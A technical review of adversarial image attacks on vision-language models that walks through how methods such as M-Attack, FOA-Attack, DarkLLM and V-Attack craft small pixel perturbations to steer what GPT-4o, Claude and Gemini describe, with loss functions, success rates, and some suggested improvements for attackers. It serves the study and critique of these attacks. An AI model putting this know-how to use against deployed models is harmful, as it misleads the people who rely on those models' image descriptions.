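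Zhao and colleagues suspect that text matching overfits the surrogate. They also cite research suggesting that models like CLIP treat a sentence as a bag of words, which would make the similarity between an image and a sentence unreliable to optimise. On UniDiffuser, text matching did almost as well as image matching. This fits the overfitting explanation because, according to *SGHA-Attack*, UniDiffuser contains CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the surrogates that Zhao and colleagues tested.

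### The gap between text and images in CLIP's space

The score of 0.570 from text matching is suspicious in itself, because a picture that the generator made to illustrate the sentence scores only 0.313.

This can happen because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. For example, a toy space could have three coordinates. The first is −0.6 for every image and +0.6 for every text, the second measures cat content, and the third measures dog content. The text "cat" would be (0.6, 0.8, 0).

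| Vector | Coordinates | Cosine with the text "cat" | Cosine with a cat picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog picture | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cat picture | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.28 | 1 |
| Dog picture, moved to the text side | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | −0.36 |

The vector in the last row contains no cat, yet it matches the text "cat" better than a real cat picture does. Crossing the gap raises an attacker's score under text matching but lowers it under image matching.

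Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, tested whether the position of the attacked image along this gap matters. They took the direction ĝ from the average image vector to the average text vector, and added a term to text matching that keeps the attacked image on the image side:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \langle f(x+\delta),\, g(c)\rangle + \lambda\,\langle g(c) - f(x+\delta),\; \hat g\rangle$$

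The targets were class names, and the perturbation budget was a generous 32/255. Two captioning models each generated a caption from the attacked encoder's summary vector. An attack counted as a success if the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, that best matched the caption. On 350 photographs, the added term raised the success rate from 44.0% to 57.4% with one captioner and from 55.7% to 64.9% with the other. Replacing ĝ with a random direction lowered the success rate.

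The captioners used the same encoder that Sawai and Zhou attacked, so overfitting to a surrogate can't explain this difference. The gap probably also contributed to the weakness of text matching in AttackVLM, though Zhao and colleagues didn't measure it.

In the same experiment, a 100% success rate on labels coincided with 44% on captions. CLIP itself classified every attacked image as the target, with or without the extra term. Classification is an easier test because the target only has to score higher than the other 999 labels, whereas a caption has to mention something close to the target.

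### From Bard to trained generators

Dong and colleagues attacked Google's Bard in 2023 with SSA-CWA, which changed how the attacker searches for the perturbation. CWA, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), uses several surrogates and looks for a perturbation that works on all of them even when the pixel values shift slightly. SSA also varies the image's frequency spectrum during the attack. Li and colleagues cite a 22% success rate on Bard, which rejected another 5% of the images.

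That rate isn't comparable with the rates of targeted attacks. As *MirrorCheck* (2024) restates it, the objective on Bard was to push the attacked image's features as far as possible from the original's, so any wrong description counted as a success. *Rethinking Model Ensemble* tested the same kind of objective with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and Bard misdescribed 12 of 100 images. In Li and colleagues' comparison with targeted attacks on GPT-4o, SSA-CWA succeeded 9% of the time.

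AdvDiffVLM builds the matching into a diffusion model, which generates the attacked image step by step and confines most of the change to visually unimportant areas. It succeeded on 2% of images in the same comparison. AnyAttack trains a network on 400 million images to produce a perturbation for any target image, so the attacker doesn't have to optimise each image separately. It succeeded on 42%, but its perturbations have a template-like pattern that Li and colleagues describe as easy to notice.

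AnyAttack's results depend heavily on its training loss. *DarkLLM* compares versions trained on the same photographs with the same surrogates and budget. On GPT-4o, a version trained only to raise cosine similarity with the target succeeded on 7% of images, while one with a contrastive loss, which also compares the target with other images, succeeded on 60%. On a second set of photographs, the rates were 29% and 40%.

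### M-Attack and the random crop

Li and colleagues began M-Attack (2025) by examining failed attacks, and found that the pixel changes in their perturbations are distributed almost uniformly. They took this as a sign that the perturbations carry no clear content. The distribution alone is weak evidence, because shuffling the pixels of a detailed picture would destroy its content but leave the distribution unchanged. Their heatmaps of where the changes accumulate are more relevant. Zhao and colleagues also saw no trace of the target in their perturbations, yet those perturbations succeeded on an open model. If visible structure matters, it matters mainly for attacking models unlike the surrogate.

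Failed attacks often led to vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues put the share at around 20%, but their own figures vary far more than that:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 6% | 11% | 45% |
| SSA-CWA | 21% | 29% | 75% |
| AnyAttack | 13% | 13% | 76% |

On Gemini, then, most failures of the two stronger attacks still disturbed the description without steering it.

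M-Attack's remedy is simple. At every step it cuts a random crop from the attacked image, enlarges the crop to full size, and raises its similarity to the target image or to a random crop of the target. The score is an average over m surrogates, here three CLIP models with different patch sizes:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\Big(f_j\big(\text{crop}(x+\delta)\big),\; f_j\big(\text{crop}'(x_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)$$

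Each crop covers between half and all of the image's area. A square crop of half the area has sides 71% as long as the image's, so it always contains the central 41% of the width and height. The centre is therefore included in every step, while the edges are included only in some. Because the crops vary in position and scale, the perturbation has to suggest the target in many partial views, and a pattern that works in only one exact alignment is of little use.

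The main test used 100 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the keywords | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| At least half of the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Judged similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Cropping the attacked image accounts for most of the improvement. Most attacks failed without it, whereas cropping the target made little difference. Rotation and translation also worked fairly well but colour changes did not, which supports the idea that the improvement comes from the shifting partial view. Using one surrogate instead of three reduced performance by about 40%. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* points out that the method is wasteful because successive crops give nearly orthogonal gradients.

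### The closest match had the lowest success

Li and colleagues also compared how similar the whole attacked image became to the whole target image under each cropping scheme. Matching the whole images without cropping gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the attacked VLMs.

Text matching showed the same pattern, with the best score on the surrogate and worse results elsewhere. The pattern also appears within a single attack. Sawai and Zhou saved the attacked image each time its similarity to the target passed a threshold, and found that captioning success didn't rise steadily with similarity. An attack can easily reach a high cosine in ways that don't carry over to another network, or even to a caption generator attached to the same one. The cosine on the surrogate is therefore no evidence that an attack works, and a tester should check the model's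 answers.

Li and colleagues also argue for crops on theoretical grounds. If an attacker matches parts of one image with parts of the other, each part can be paired with the one most similar to it, so the total distance can be smaller than the distance between the whole images. They conclude that the perturbations will be stronger. But this assumes that a smaller distance makes a stronger attack, and their own comparison of whole images is a counterexample. Their explanation that crops prevent overfitting is more convincing.

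### How 95% and 13% describe the same images

The keyword rates on GPT-4o show how the 100 images divide:

| Share of the target's keywords in the description | Images |
|---|---|
| All | 13 |
| Half or more, but not all | 41 |
| A quarter or more, but less than half | 28 |
| Less than a quarter | 18 |

Only five images failed by judged similarity, so at least 13 of the 18 images in the last row count as successes, even though their descriptions contain less than a quarter of the target's keywords. There are as many successes of this kind as complete matches.

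The rate for complete matches is low partly because every keyword has to appear in the same description. If every image had three keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and each appeared independently with a probability of one half, then 87.5% of descriptions would contain at least one, 50% at least two, and 12.5% all three. The actual figures are 82%, 54% and 13%. The agreement is partly luck, since the number of keywords varies between images and "cake" makes "eating" more likely. Still, M-Attack seems to get roughly half of the target's content across in a typical case, so the 95% overstates how much of the scene is conveyed, and any one element appears more often than 13% of the time.

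A larger perturbation budget mostly increases resemblance. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the success rate on GPT-4o, measured by judged similarity, rose from 82% to 95%, while complete matches went from 12 to 13 images. Reasoning models were no harder to attack. OpenAI's o1 had a success rate of 94%, with complete matches for 20% of images. Li and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text and inherit the same misperception as non-reasoning models.

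### The claim that changing three concepts succeeds less than 10% of the time

Nie and colleagues claim that changing three concepts succeeds less than 10% of the time. They probably base this on M-Attack's complete-match rates. In the main comparison these are 13%, 11% and 3%, which average 9%, although two of the three are above 10%. Li and colleagues tested five more models and found rates of 20%, 17%, 15%, 6% and 3%, which bring the average over all eight models to 11%.

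Even a complete match does not mean that M-Attack edited three chosen concepts. The keywords are not an input to the attack, and its loss does not give "cake" priority over the tablecloth. The keywords also have no counterparts in the source image, such as a dog that the cat is meant to replace.

The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well an attacker could make three chosen edits. The attacker might do better, because the loss could concentrate on three concepts instead of a whole scene. The attacker might also do worse, because a proper edit has to remove the old concepts and preserve everything else, and M-Attack's score requires neither.

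Nie and colleagues provide more relevant evidence themselves. They gave the earlier attacks the task of changing one concept, and scored the captions from 0 to 1 with half marks:

| Attack | Score on GPT-4o, one concept (Nie and colleagues) | Success on GPT-4o, whole scene (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, image matching | 0.039 | 2% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 0.031 | 2% |
| AnyAttack | 0.030 | 42% |
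| SSA-CWA | 0.285 | 9% |
| M-Attack | 0.544 | 95% |

M-Attack is far ahead in both columns, but AnyAttack and SSA-CWA change places. Part of the reason might be that an attack can be good at whole scenes and bad at single concepts. The two tests must also differ in how AnyAttack was run or in what targets it was given, because its score is too low for the first explanation alone. If it had replaced the scene in 42% of these images, as in Li and colleagues' test, most of their captions would no longer have named the source object, and each of those would have earned at least half a mark, making the average around 0.2 or higher.

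By the bounds given earlier, M-Attack's score of 0.544 is consistent with full success on 9% to 54% of captions, and it doesn't measure the rest of the scene.

### Finer matching and written targets

Later attacks match more of the target image. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, argue that the summary vector omits the detail in the patch features. Their attack, FOA-Attack, keeps the match between summary vectors and adds one between patches. It sorts the patch features of each image into three clusters (five if the attack fails) and takes the centre of each cluster. It then looks for the cheapest way to assign the attacked image's centres to the target's, a problem known as optimal transport, where the cost of a pair is one minus its cosine. The loss for one surrogate is

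$$\mathcal{L} = \big(1 - \cos(X, Y)\big) + \eta \sum_{a,b} C_{ab}\,\pi_{ab}$$

where X and Y are the two summary vectors, C_ab is the cost of pairing centre a with centre b, and π_ab is the share of a assigned to b. FOA-Attack also gives more weight to surrogates on which the loss is falling slowly.

This makes the match finer, but not more selective. Suppose the source photograph's clusters are the dog, the sofa and the woman, and the target's are the cat, the car and the snow. Optimal transport requires every cluster centre to be matched. If the dog is matched to the cat, the sofa has to be matched to the car or the snow, and the woman to whichever remains. The loss then pulls all three towards their matches. *SGHA-Attack* likewise adds terms for the target text, anchor images and intermediate layers to one weighted sum.

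Two attacks from 2026 let the attacker describe the target in words. With *DarkLLM*, the attacker writes an instruction to make a VLM identify the image as, say, a pair of stuffed bears. A small language model converts the instruction into a vector, and a generator converts the vector into a perturbation. The training loss is one minus the cosine between the summary vectors of the attacked image and a target photograph, so the instruction only selects which whole scene to imitate, even if it names a single object.

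DarkLLM's generator also never receives the source photograph. The same perturbation has to work on any image, so it can't depend on where the dog is or whether there is one. On GPT-4o, DarkLLM succeeded on 67.7% of images, where success meant a judged similarity above 0.3, and mean similarity over all images was 0.28. The successes therefore average at most 0.41, again below the rating for a shared subject. With longer and more detailed target captions, success fell to 63.0% and mean similarity to 0.26.

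*Attacking Gray-Box Large Vision-Language Models with Adaptive SVD-Structured Adversarial Alignment* (ICML 2026) returns to matching an image with text. The attacker has access to the VLM's own vision encoder, so the attack depends less on transfer, where text matching did badly. The method defines a subspace from the target texts using singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors. It then projects the image's features onto that subspace and aligns them there. A language model expands the target text into several fuller descriptions, and optimal transport matches detailed image features with these. The added context gives the attack more of a scene to reproduce, which helps in matching a whole target but works against changing a single concept.

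### Why one vector for a scene gives no handle on one object

All these attacks use a target image that differs from the source in nearly every way. For example, Jia and colleagues draw their target photographs at random from a standard dataset. To lower the loss, the attack has to override the sofa and the woman as well as the dog. M-Attack's crops spread this effect across the image, because even a crop that misses the dog is optimized to resemble the target.

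An obvious fix is to edit the source photograph so that a cat sits in the dog's place, and to use the edited picture as the target. The sofa and the woman are then part of what the attack tries to match. But the score is still a single number. Suppose a summary vector has one coordinate each for dog, cat, sofa and woman, with a 1 for whatever is present. The target is (0, 1, 1, 1), and the possible results compare as follows:

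| What the attacked image's vector contains | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| Dog, sofa, woman (no attack) | 0.67 |
| Sofa, woman | 0.82 |
| Cat, sofa | 0.82 |
| Cat, dog, sofa, woman | 0.87 |
| Cat, sofa, woman | 1 |

The unaltered photograph already scores 0.67. An attack that removes the dog and adds nothing gets the same score as one that makes the swap but loses the woman, and an attack that leaves the dog in place scores higher than both. Only a score close to 1 guarantees the intended edit. The crops that helped M-Attack transfer also lowered the similarity it reached, so an attacker who can't inspect the VLM may have to accept a lower similarity than this kind of edit requires.

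Even a perfect match wouldn't determine which part of the image changes. For example, an image might have two patches, one showing the dog and one showing the wall, with their average as the summary. With coordinates for dog and cat, the patches are (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the summary is (0.5, 0). The attacker wants (0, 0.5). Changing the dog patch to (0, 1) achieves this, but so does changing only the wall patch, to (−1, 1), since (1, 0) and (−1, 1) also average to (0, 0.5). CLIP's summary is more complicated than an average, but it also compresses hundreds of patches into one vector, and many different sets of patches give the same result.

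The loss is the same for these two solutions, but they affect a VLM differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch features, and most of the information about an object is in and around the patches that the object covers. If the attack has put the cat's features in the wall patches, the language model still receives the dog's features from the dog patches. To prevent this, the attacker has to include the dog patches in the loss.

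## Isolating one concept inside the image encoder

An attacker who wants to turn the dog into a cat without changing the sofa or the woman can apply the loss to the dog's patches instead of a summary of the scene. The attacker then needs a way to find those patches, and a vector at each one that mainly describes what the patch shows. V-Attack, which Nie and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, uses value features for both. They argue that the more common patch features are too entangled for precise changes. V-Attack scores higher than earlier attacks, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the attack works.

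### How the rest of the scene gets into a patch

In the toy example with one patch of fur and two of grass, the attention output at the fur patch was half grass. The encoder adds this output to the patch's existing vector, (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5), which makes the fur patch a quarter grass. Suppose every layer uses the same attention weights, the values equal the vectors themselves, and each grass patch gives the fur patch a weight of 0.2. The share of grass at the fur patch rises to 41% after two layers and 52% after three. After 23 layers it is 71% at all three patches, so their vectors no longer distinguish fur from grass.

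Real encoders don't end up like this, because their learned matrices can put content from other patches into separate coordinates. But they do mix some content between patches. Nie and colleagues found that the attention weights of randomly chosen patches in CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, spread over unrelated parts of the image.

Large vision transformers also turn a few patches into storage for the whole scene. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied this mainly in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. About 2% of its patch vectors are roughly ten times as long as the rest. They first stand out around layer 15 of 40, at patches that look much like their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single vectors to find out what each kind contains:

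| Task | Ordinary vector | Long vector |
|---|---|---|
| Say where in the image the patch was | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels | error 18.4 | error 25.2 |
| Name the ImageNet class of the whole image | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| Name the type of aircraft in the whole image | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

The long vectors contain less about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses patches with little content as working memory. When they trained networks with a few extra empty tokens, called registers, the long patch vectors disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and controls these vectors without retraining the network.

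It isn't clear that this does much harm in CLIP-style encoders. Adding registers raised DINOv2's score from 35.3 to 55.4 on a test of finding objects from feature maps. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, also has long vectors, but its score fell slightly with registers, from 38.8 to 37.1.

### A few strong channels

Another problem with CLIP's patch features is that almost all of them have very large values in the same few channels (coordinates of the feature vector). *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in CLIP-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP, the largest values in the last layer are nearly 90 times those in early layers.

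A toy example shows why this matters for attacks that use cosine similarity. Suppose the three coordinates of an embedding represent a strong channel, dog content and grass content, in that order. The text "dog" has the embedding (0, 1, 0).

| Strong channel | Dog patch | Lawn patch | Cosine between the patches | Cosine of the dog patch with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (20, 3, 0) | (20, 0, 3) | 0.98 | 0.15 |
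| 2 | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 3) | 0.31 | 0.83 |

When the strong channel is 20, cosine similarity barely distinguishes the two patches, and removing the dog would change the dog patch's similarity to "dog" by only 0.15. An attack that follows this score therefore gets little reward for changing the dog. The dog content is still there, though, and a network that reads only the second coordinate gets 3 at one patch and 0 at the other in both rows.

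Lan and colleagues measured the effect with normalised entropy. For a feature map X with n patches and d channels, they apply a softmax to all its entries and compute

$$H(X) = -\frac{1}{\log(nd)}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{X_{ij}}}{\sum_{m,l} e^{X_{ml}}}$$

The entropy H of a vector is 1 if all its entries are equal and close to 0 if a few dominate. In CLIP-B/16, the entropy of the vectors passed from layer to layer drops to nearly zero by the middle of the network, while the entropy of the attention outputs stays at 1. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, shows no such difference.

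Nie and colleagues used the same formula on CLIP-L/14. The entropy of patch features drops sharply in the middle layers while that of value features stays high, which they take as a sign that value features retain richer local information. But entropy doesn't measure that. A feature map with the same number in every entry contains no information, yet its entropy is 1, the maximum. Entropy also depends on scale. The entries (0, 0, 0, 1) have an entropy of 0.91 and (0, 0, 0, 10) an entropy of 0.001, although the two vectors point in the same direction and cosine similarity treats them alike. The entropy result therefore confirms that patch features have a few strong channels, but it doesn't show whether value features are local.

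### Value features in image segmentation

Research on segmentation provides better evidence. In 2021, Zhou, Loy and Dai, in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, found that the last layer's value features match text patch by patch. Their argument starts from how CLIP forms its summary vector s. The last attention step takes a weighted sum of the patches' values and applies a linear layer F. Because F is linear, it can move inside the sum, and the match with a caption vector t becomes

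$$s = \sum_i w_i\,F(v_i), \qquad s \cdot t = \sum_i w_i\,\big(F(v_i)\cdot t\big)$$

The match between image and caption is thus a weighted sum of the matches between individual patches and the caption. Training can raise the total for "a dog on a lawn" by moving the value features of the dog's patches towards "dog". The formula is only approximate for CLIP's vision transformers, because they also add the class token's previous vector and apply a feed-forward step.

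CLIP's loss uses only the class token's output, so it does not train the final patch features to match text. This alone could explain why they match text poorly, whether or not they are entangled.

MaskCLIP, by Zhou and colleagues, discards the last layer's attention weights and assigns each patch the class name that best matches its transformed value feature. According to Lan and colleagues, this raised the mean overlap score on the COCO-Stuff dataset from 4.4% to 16.4%. Later methods such as CLIP Surgery and SCLIP kept the weighted sum but gave more weight to patches with similar values, queries or keys, and reached about 20%. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes the value-only setup as a widely adopted reference. Value features are clearly better than patch features for labelling patches, but at 16.4% the resulting map of the objects is still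 far from accurate.

Lan and colleagues also tested where the noise in the patch features comes from. In the last layer, the encoder adds the attention output to the layer's input. They scored the parts separately on the same dataset:

| Vectors compared with the class names | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Last layer's input | 0.01% |
| Last layer's attention output | 11.6% |
| Sum of the two | 4.4% |

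The attention output mixes patches together, yet it scores more than twice as high as the sum of that output and the layer's input. So the last round of mixing can't be the main problem, and Lan and colleagues attribute the lower score to the added input and its strong channels. However, the value features are computed from that same input, so it must contain all the information MaskCLIP uses, in a form that doesn't show up in its cosine similarity with text.

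These results are mostly for CLIP-B/16. In the larger CLIP-L/14, the vectors entering the last layer are much longer, and weighting patches by how similar their queries or keys are did worse than leaving CLIP unchanged.

### V-Attack's evidence from text similarity

Nie and colleagues compared vectors from CLIP-L/14 after projecting them into the space shared with text. They found that the same channels dominate the patch features and the class token's output, while the value features are much more even across channels.

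They then compared both kinds of feature with words. The highest similarity between any patch and "dog" was 0.28 for value features and 0.22 for patch features. For "horse", it was 0.33 and 0.25. In their maps for a handful of photographs, value features match a word mostly where the object is, while the maps for patch features look chaotic.

The maps are more informative than the peaks because an attacker needs contrast between the dog's patches and the others. A peak of 0.28 on the dog would be useless if the sofa scored 0.27, and in the toy example above, weakening the strong channel raises the peak without adding any dog content. MaskCLIP's overlap scores measure this contrast over a whole dataset, so they support V-Attack's choice of feature better than Nie and colleagues' own figures do.

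### How V-Attack selects patches and changes them

V-Attack needs a source word and a target word, here "dog" and "cat", and one or more surrogates. In each of 200 steps, it

1. cuts a random crop with at least 75% of the image's area and enlarges it to full size,
2. extracts the last layer's value features from each surrogate,
3. applies self-attention to them, with the value features serving as queries, keys and values,
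4. projects the results into the shared space and computes each patch's cosine with "dog",
5. selects the patches whose cosine exceeds a threshold, and
6. changes the pixels to make the selected patches less similar to "dog" and more similar to "cat".

Step 3, which Nie and colleagues call self-value enhancement, mixes patches again, but mostly similar ones. In the fur and grass example, suppose the scaled score is 3 for identical values and 0 for unrelated ones. The fur patch's weights are then 0.91 for itself and 0.05 for each grass patch, so it stays 91% fur instead of 50%.

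The threshold τ is halfway between the highest and lowest similarity to the source word. Let s_i(dog) be the cosine for patch i. The selected set I and the score J that the attack raises are

$$\tau = \tfrac12\big(\max_i s_i(\text{dog}) + \min_i s_i(\text{dog})\big), \qquad I = \{i : s_i(\text{dog}) > \tau\}$$

$$J = \sum_{i \in I}\big[s_i(\text{cat}) - s_i(\text{dog})\big]$$

With several surrogates, the attack adds up their scores. Here are five invented patches, at the start and partway through an attack:

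| Patch | "dog", start | "cat", start | "dog", later | "cat", later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Dog's body | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Woman | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Sofa | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Wall | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

At the start, τ = (0.28 + 0.08)/2 = 0.18. The attack selects the two patches showing the dog's head and body, and J = (0.20 − 0.28) + (0.18 − 0.24) = −0.14. Later, their combined score reaches 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23, as intended.

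But the published algorithm recomputes the threshold at every step from the attacked image. In the later columns the highest similarity to "dog" is the woman's 0.16, so τ falls to 0.12, and the attack starts to select the woman and the sofa too and push them towards "cat". The word "dog" identifies the right patches less reliably as the attack removes the dog. Nie and colleagues don't report how the selection changes during an attack. An attacker could avoid the problem by selecting patches once, on the clean image, and tracking them through the crops.

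The midpoint also depends on only two patches. If the wall scored −0.10 instead of 0.08, the threshold would be 0.09 and the rule would select the woman and the sofa from the start. Unless all similarities are equal, the rule also selects something in an image without a dog.

Subtracting one text similarity from the other prevents an attacked image from scoring well just by crossing the gap between CLIP's image and text regions, an advantage that Nie and colleagues don't mention. This shortcut was one reason that matching a whole image with text worked badly in earlier attacks. In the toy space from that discussion, "cat" was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and "dog" would be (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their difference is (0, 0.8, −0.8), so the part that all texts share cancels out, and crossing the gap doesn't change the score.

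J includes only the selected patches, so it does not penalize changes elsewhere. The attack is also allowed to change any pixel in the image, because after 23 layers of mixing, pixels on the sofa affect the dog's value features.

### Results, and where the 36% comes from

Nie and colleagues used 300 photographs from the COCO dataset. The source was always the most visually dominant object, so the results don't cover less prominent objects. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255, and captions and answers were scored from 0 to 1, with half marks. M-Attack, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, used the same three surrogates as the main version of V-Attack.

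| | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL2 | DeepSeek-VL | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Captions** | | | | | |
| M-Attack | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.483 | 0.544 | 0.450 |
| V-Attack | 0.504 | 0.536 | 0.560 | 0.668 | 0.567 |
| V-Attack, one surrogate | 0.554 | 0.283 | 0.210 | 0.445 | 0.373 |
| **Questions** | | | | | |
| M-Attack | 0.363 | 0.409 | 0.398 | 0.475 | 0.411 |
| V-Attack | 0.453 | 0.555 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.560 |
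| V-Attack, one surrogate | 0.542 | 0.352 | 0.240 | 0.391 | 0.381 |

The paper reports averages of 0.354 and 0.355 for one surrogate, but the four models' scores average 0.373 and 0.381. Its text also gives V-Attack's caption average as 0.549, but the correct value is 0.567, as shown in the table.

Nie and colleagues claim an average improvement of 36% over the best earlier methods. That is the relative gain on questions alone (0.560/0.411 = 1.36). The gain is 26% on captions (0.567/0.450 = 1.26) and 31% on both tasks together. In absolute terms, V-Attack scores 0.12 higher on captions and 0.15 higher on questions. It is ahead in all eight comparisons, though chance might explain the smallest difference, on DeepSeek-VL's captions.

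On newer commercial models, V-Attack scored 0.534 on captions and 0.405 on questions against GPT-5, and 0.453 and 0.440 against Gemini 2.5. Claude-4 was the hardest to attack, at 0.263 and 0.217. Reasoning didn't consistently protect models, since OpenAI's o3 had the highest caption score of this group, 0.589. Nie and colleagues didn't test earlier attacks on these models, so the scores don't show whether using value features makes attacks on them more effective.

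Simple defences had a limited effect on the attack. On LLaVA-1.5, blurring the image lowered the caption score from 0.504 to 0.417, while JPEG compression left it about the same, at 0.517.

### Which part of V-Attack does the work

M-Attack imitates a whole target image and doesn't single out any patches, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of value features. Nie and colleagues therefore removed parts of V-Attack one at a time. These are the scores on questions for DeepSeek-VL:

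| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full V-Attack | 0.636 |
| Without self-value enhancement | 0.521 |
| Without selecting patches | 0.463 |

Selecting patches contributes most to V-Attack's results when DeepSeek-VL answers questions about an image. Self-value enhancement also helps on this task, but it made almost no difference to the same model's captions. V-Attack has its largest lead over M-Attack on these questions, so V-Attack's parts may contribute less elsewhere.

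Additional mixing can raise the score, which counts somewhat against the claim that mixing makes patch features a poor target. Which patches the encoder mixes seems to matter more than whether it mixes them.

Nie and colleagues built two further attacks to compare patch features with value features. One of them, Patch-Attack, uses the same surrogates and crops as V-Attack but changes the patch features of the whole image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 16/255, its caption scores were 0.388 for LLaVA-1.5 (against 0.471 for V-Attack), 0.325 for InternVL2 (against 0.424) and 0.349 for DeepSeek-VL (against 0.421). Patch-Attack also lacks patch selection, so these gaps of 0.07 to 0.10 don't show that value features are better. On DeepSeek-VL's questions, selection alone raised the score by 0.17.

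X-Attack is the fairer comparison, since it also selects patches and differs from V-Attack only in using patch features. V-Attack did better on every model and both tasks, though the paper shows this only in a chart. The comparison still doesn't show whether value features are better at finding the dog, at changing it, or both. If X-Attack selects patches by their patch features' similarity to "dog", it often selects the wrong ones, judging by Nie and colleagues' own maps. Separating the two effects would require selecting patches with value features and then changing the patch features at the same positions.

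Nie and colleagues also extended the one-surrogate version to the value features of the last four layers. Scores rose on every model, for example from 0.554 to 0.640 on LLaVA-1.5's captions and from 0.283 to 0.465 on InternVL2's. LLaVA-1.5 is the easiest target because the surrogate in this test is its own encoder. LLaVA-1.5 reads the input to the last layer, so an attack that also covers earlier layers more directly affects what the language model receives.

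### Where a VLM's object information sits

Neo and colleagues found that replacing an object's visual tokens and their immediate neighbours in LLaVA-1.5 removed the object from most descriptions. Replacing 40 random tokens, slightly more than in that test, removed it in only 2% of cases. This is evidence that patch features are less entangled than Nie and colleagues suggest. If they were that entangled, a VLM that reads them would have trouble telling which object is where, and deleting the dog's patches would not remove the dog from the description.

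Answers to "Is there a [object] in this image?" were harder to change than descriptions. Replacing the object's own tokens changed 15% of correct answers from "yes" to "no", and replacing the neighbouring tokens as well raised this to 51%. The corresponding rates for descriptions were 33% and 72%. An attack that removes a dog from the caption may therefore still fail when the user asks whether the image contains one.

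Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the test with more careful controls. They painted each object out of its photograph with a realistic background, and kept only images in which the model then no longer reported the object. For LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, they asked the model to list the objects in the image:

| Visual tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Object listed |
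|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% |
| Object without its outermost patches | 3% | 55.3% |
| Whole object | 8% | 19.4% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 14% | 11.3% |
| Random tokens | 8% | 56.6% |
| Unusually long vectors | 1% | 59.5% |

Replacing the long vectors that store information about the whole scene made no real difference, so the model doesn't depend on them to list objects. In the second row, a thin border of untouched patches was usually enough for the model to recognise the object, although the effect is weaker for small objects, which have no interior to replace. This matters for attackers because V-Attack's threshold picks the patches most similar to "dog" and could leave out those at the edge, which contain both fur and sofa.

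Shuffling the tokens within the object didn't affect whether the model listed it. Recognition seems to depend more on the content of the patches than on their arrangement.

In a newer model, InternVL-3.5, replacing the object's tokens lowered the rate from 83.3% to 33.2%. This model receives the image as both a small overview and several enlarged tiles. Replacing the object in the overview alone lowered the rate by 9.5 points, and replacing it in the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6 points. An attack on such a model has to change the dog in both versions of the image.

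In *Concepts Are Distributions*, Bhattacharjee (2026) left the photograph unchanged and edited the vectors at the input of LLaVA-1.5's connector, replacing those inside an object's bounding box with artificial vectors for another object. A version that needs only 20 KB of stored data per object made the model name the new object in 59.3% of captions, and a 36 KB version did so in 62.7%. When asked directly, the model confirmed the new object in 88% of cases and an unrelated absent object in only 5%, but it still confirmed the original object in half of cases.

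Location mattered much more for removing the old object than for adding the new one. When Bhattacharjee replaced a square of the same area in the centre of the image instead of the object's own box, the share of captions that named the new object fell from 59% to 52%. The share that named the new object and no longer named the old one fell from 42% to 17%.

These vectors are the last layer's input, the same kind that matched text badly in Lan and colleagues' test, but they can evidently support a change from one object to another. But someone who can only submit images can't make Bhattacharjee's edit, and a small change to the pixels may not be able to produce the required vectors.

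Her results also raise a doubt about V-Attack's target, because J pulls every selected patch towards the same text vector. When Bhattacharjee wrote one average vector for the new object into every position, the model named that object in only 2% of captions. Adding a tuned text direction to the existing vectors gave 32%. The 59.3% came from vectors that varied from patch to patch, as a real object's do. The comparison is loose, since V-Attack doesn't make all its value features identical, but a target that varies suitably across patches might work better than a single word.

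### Is entanglement the right explanation?

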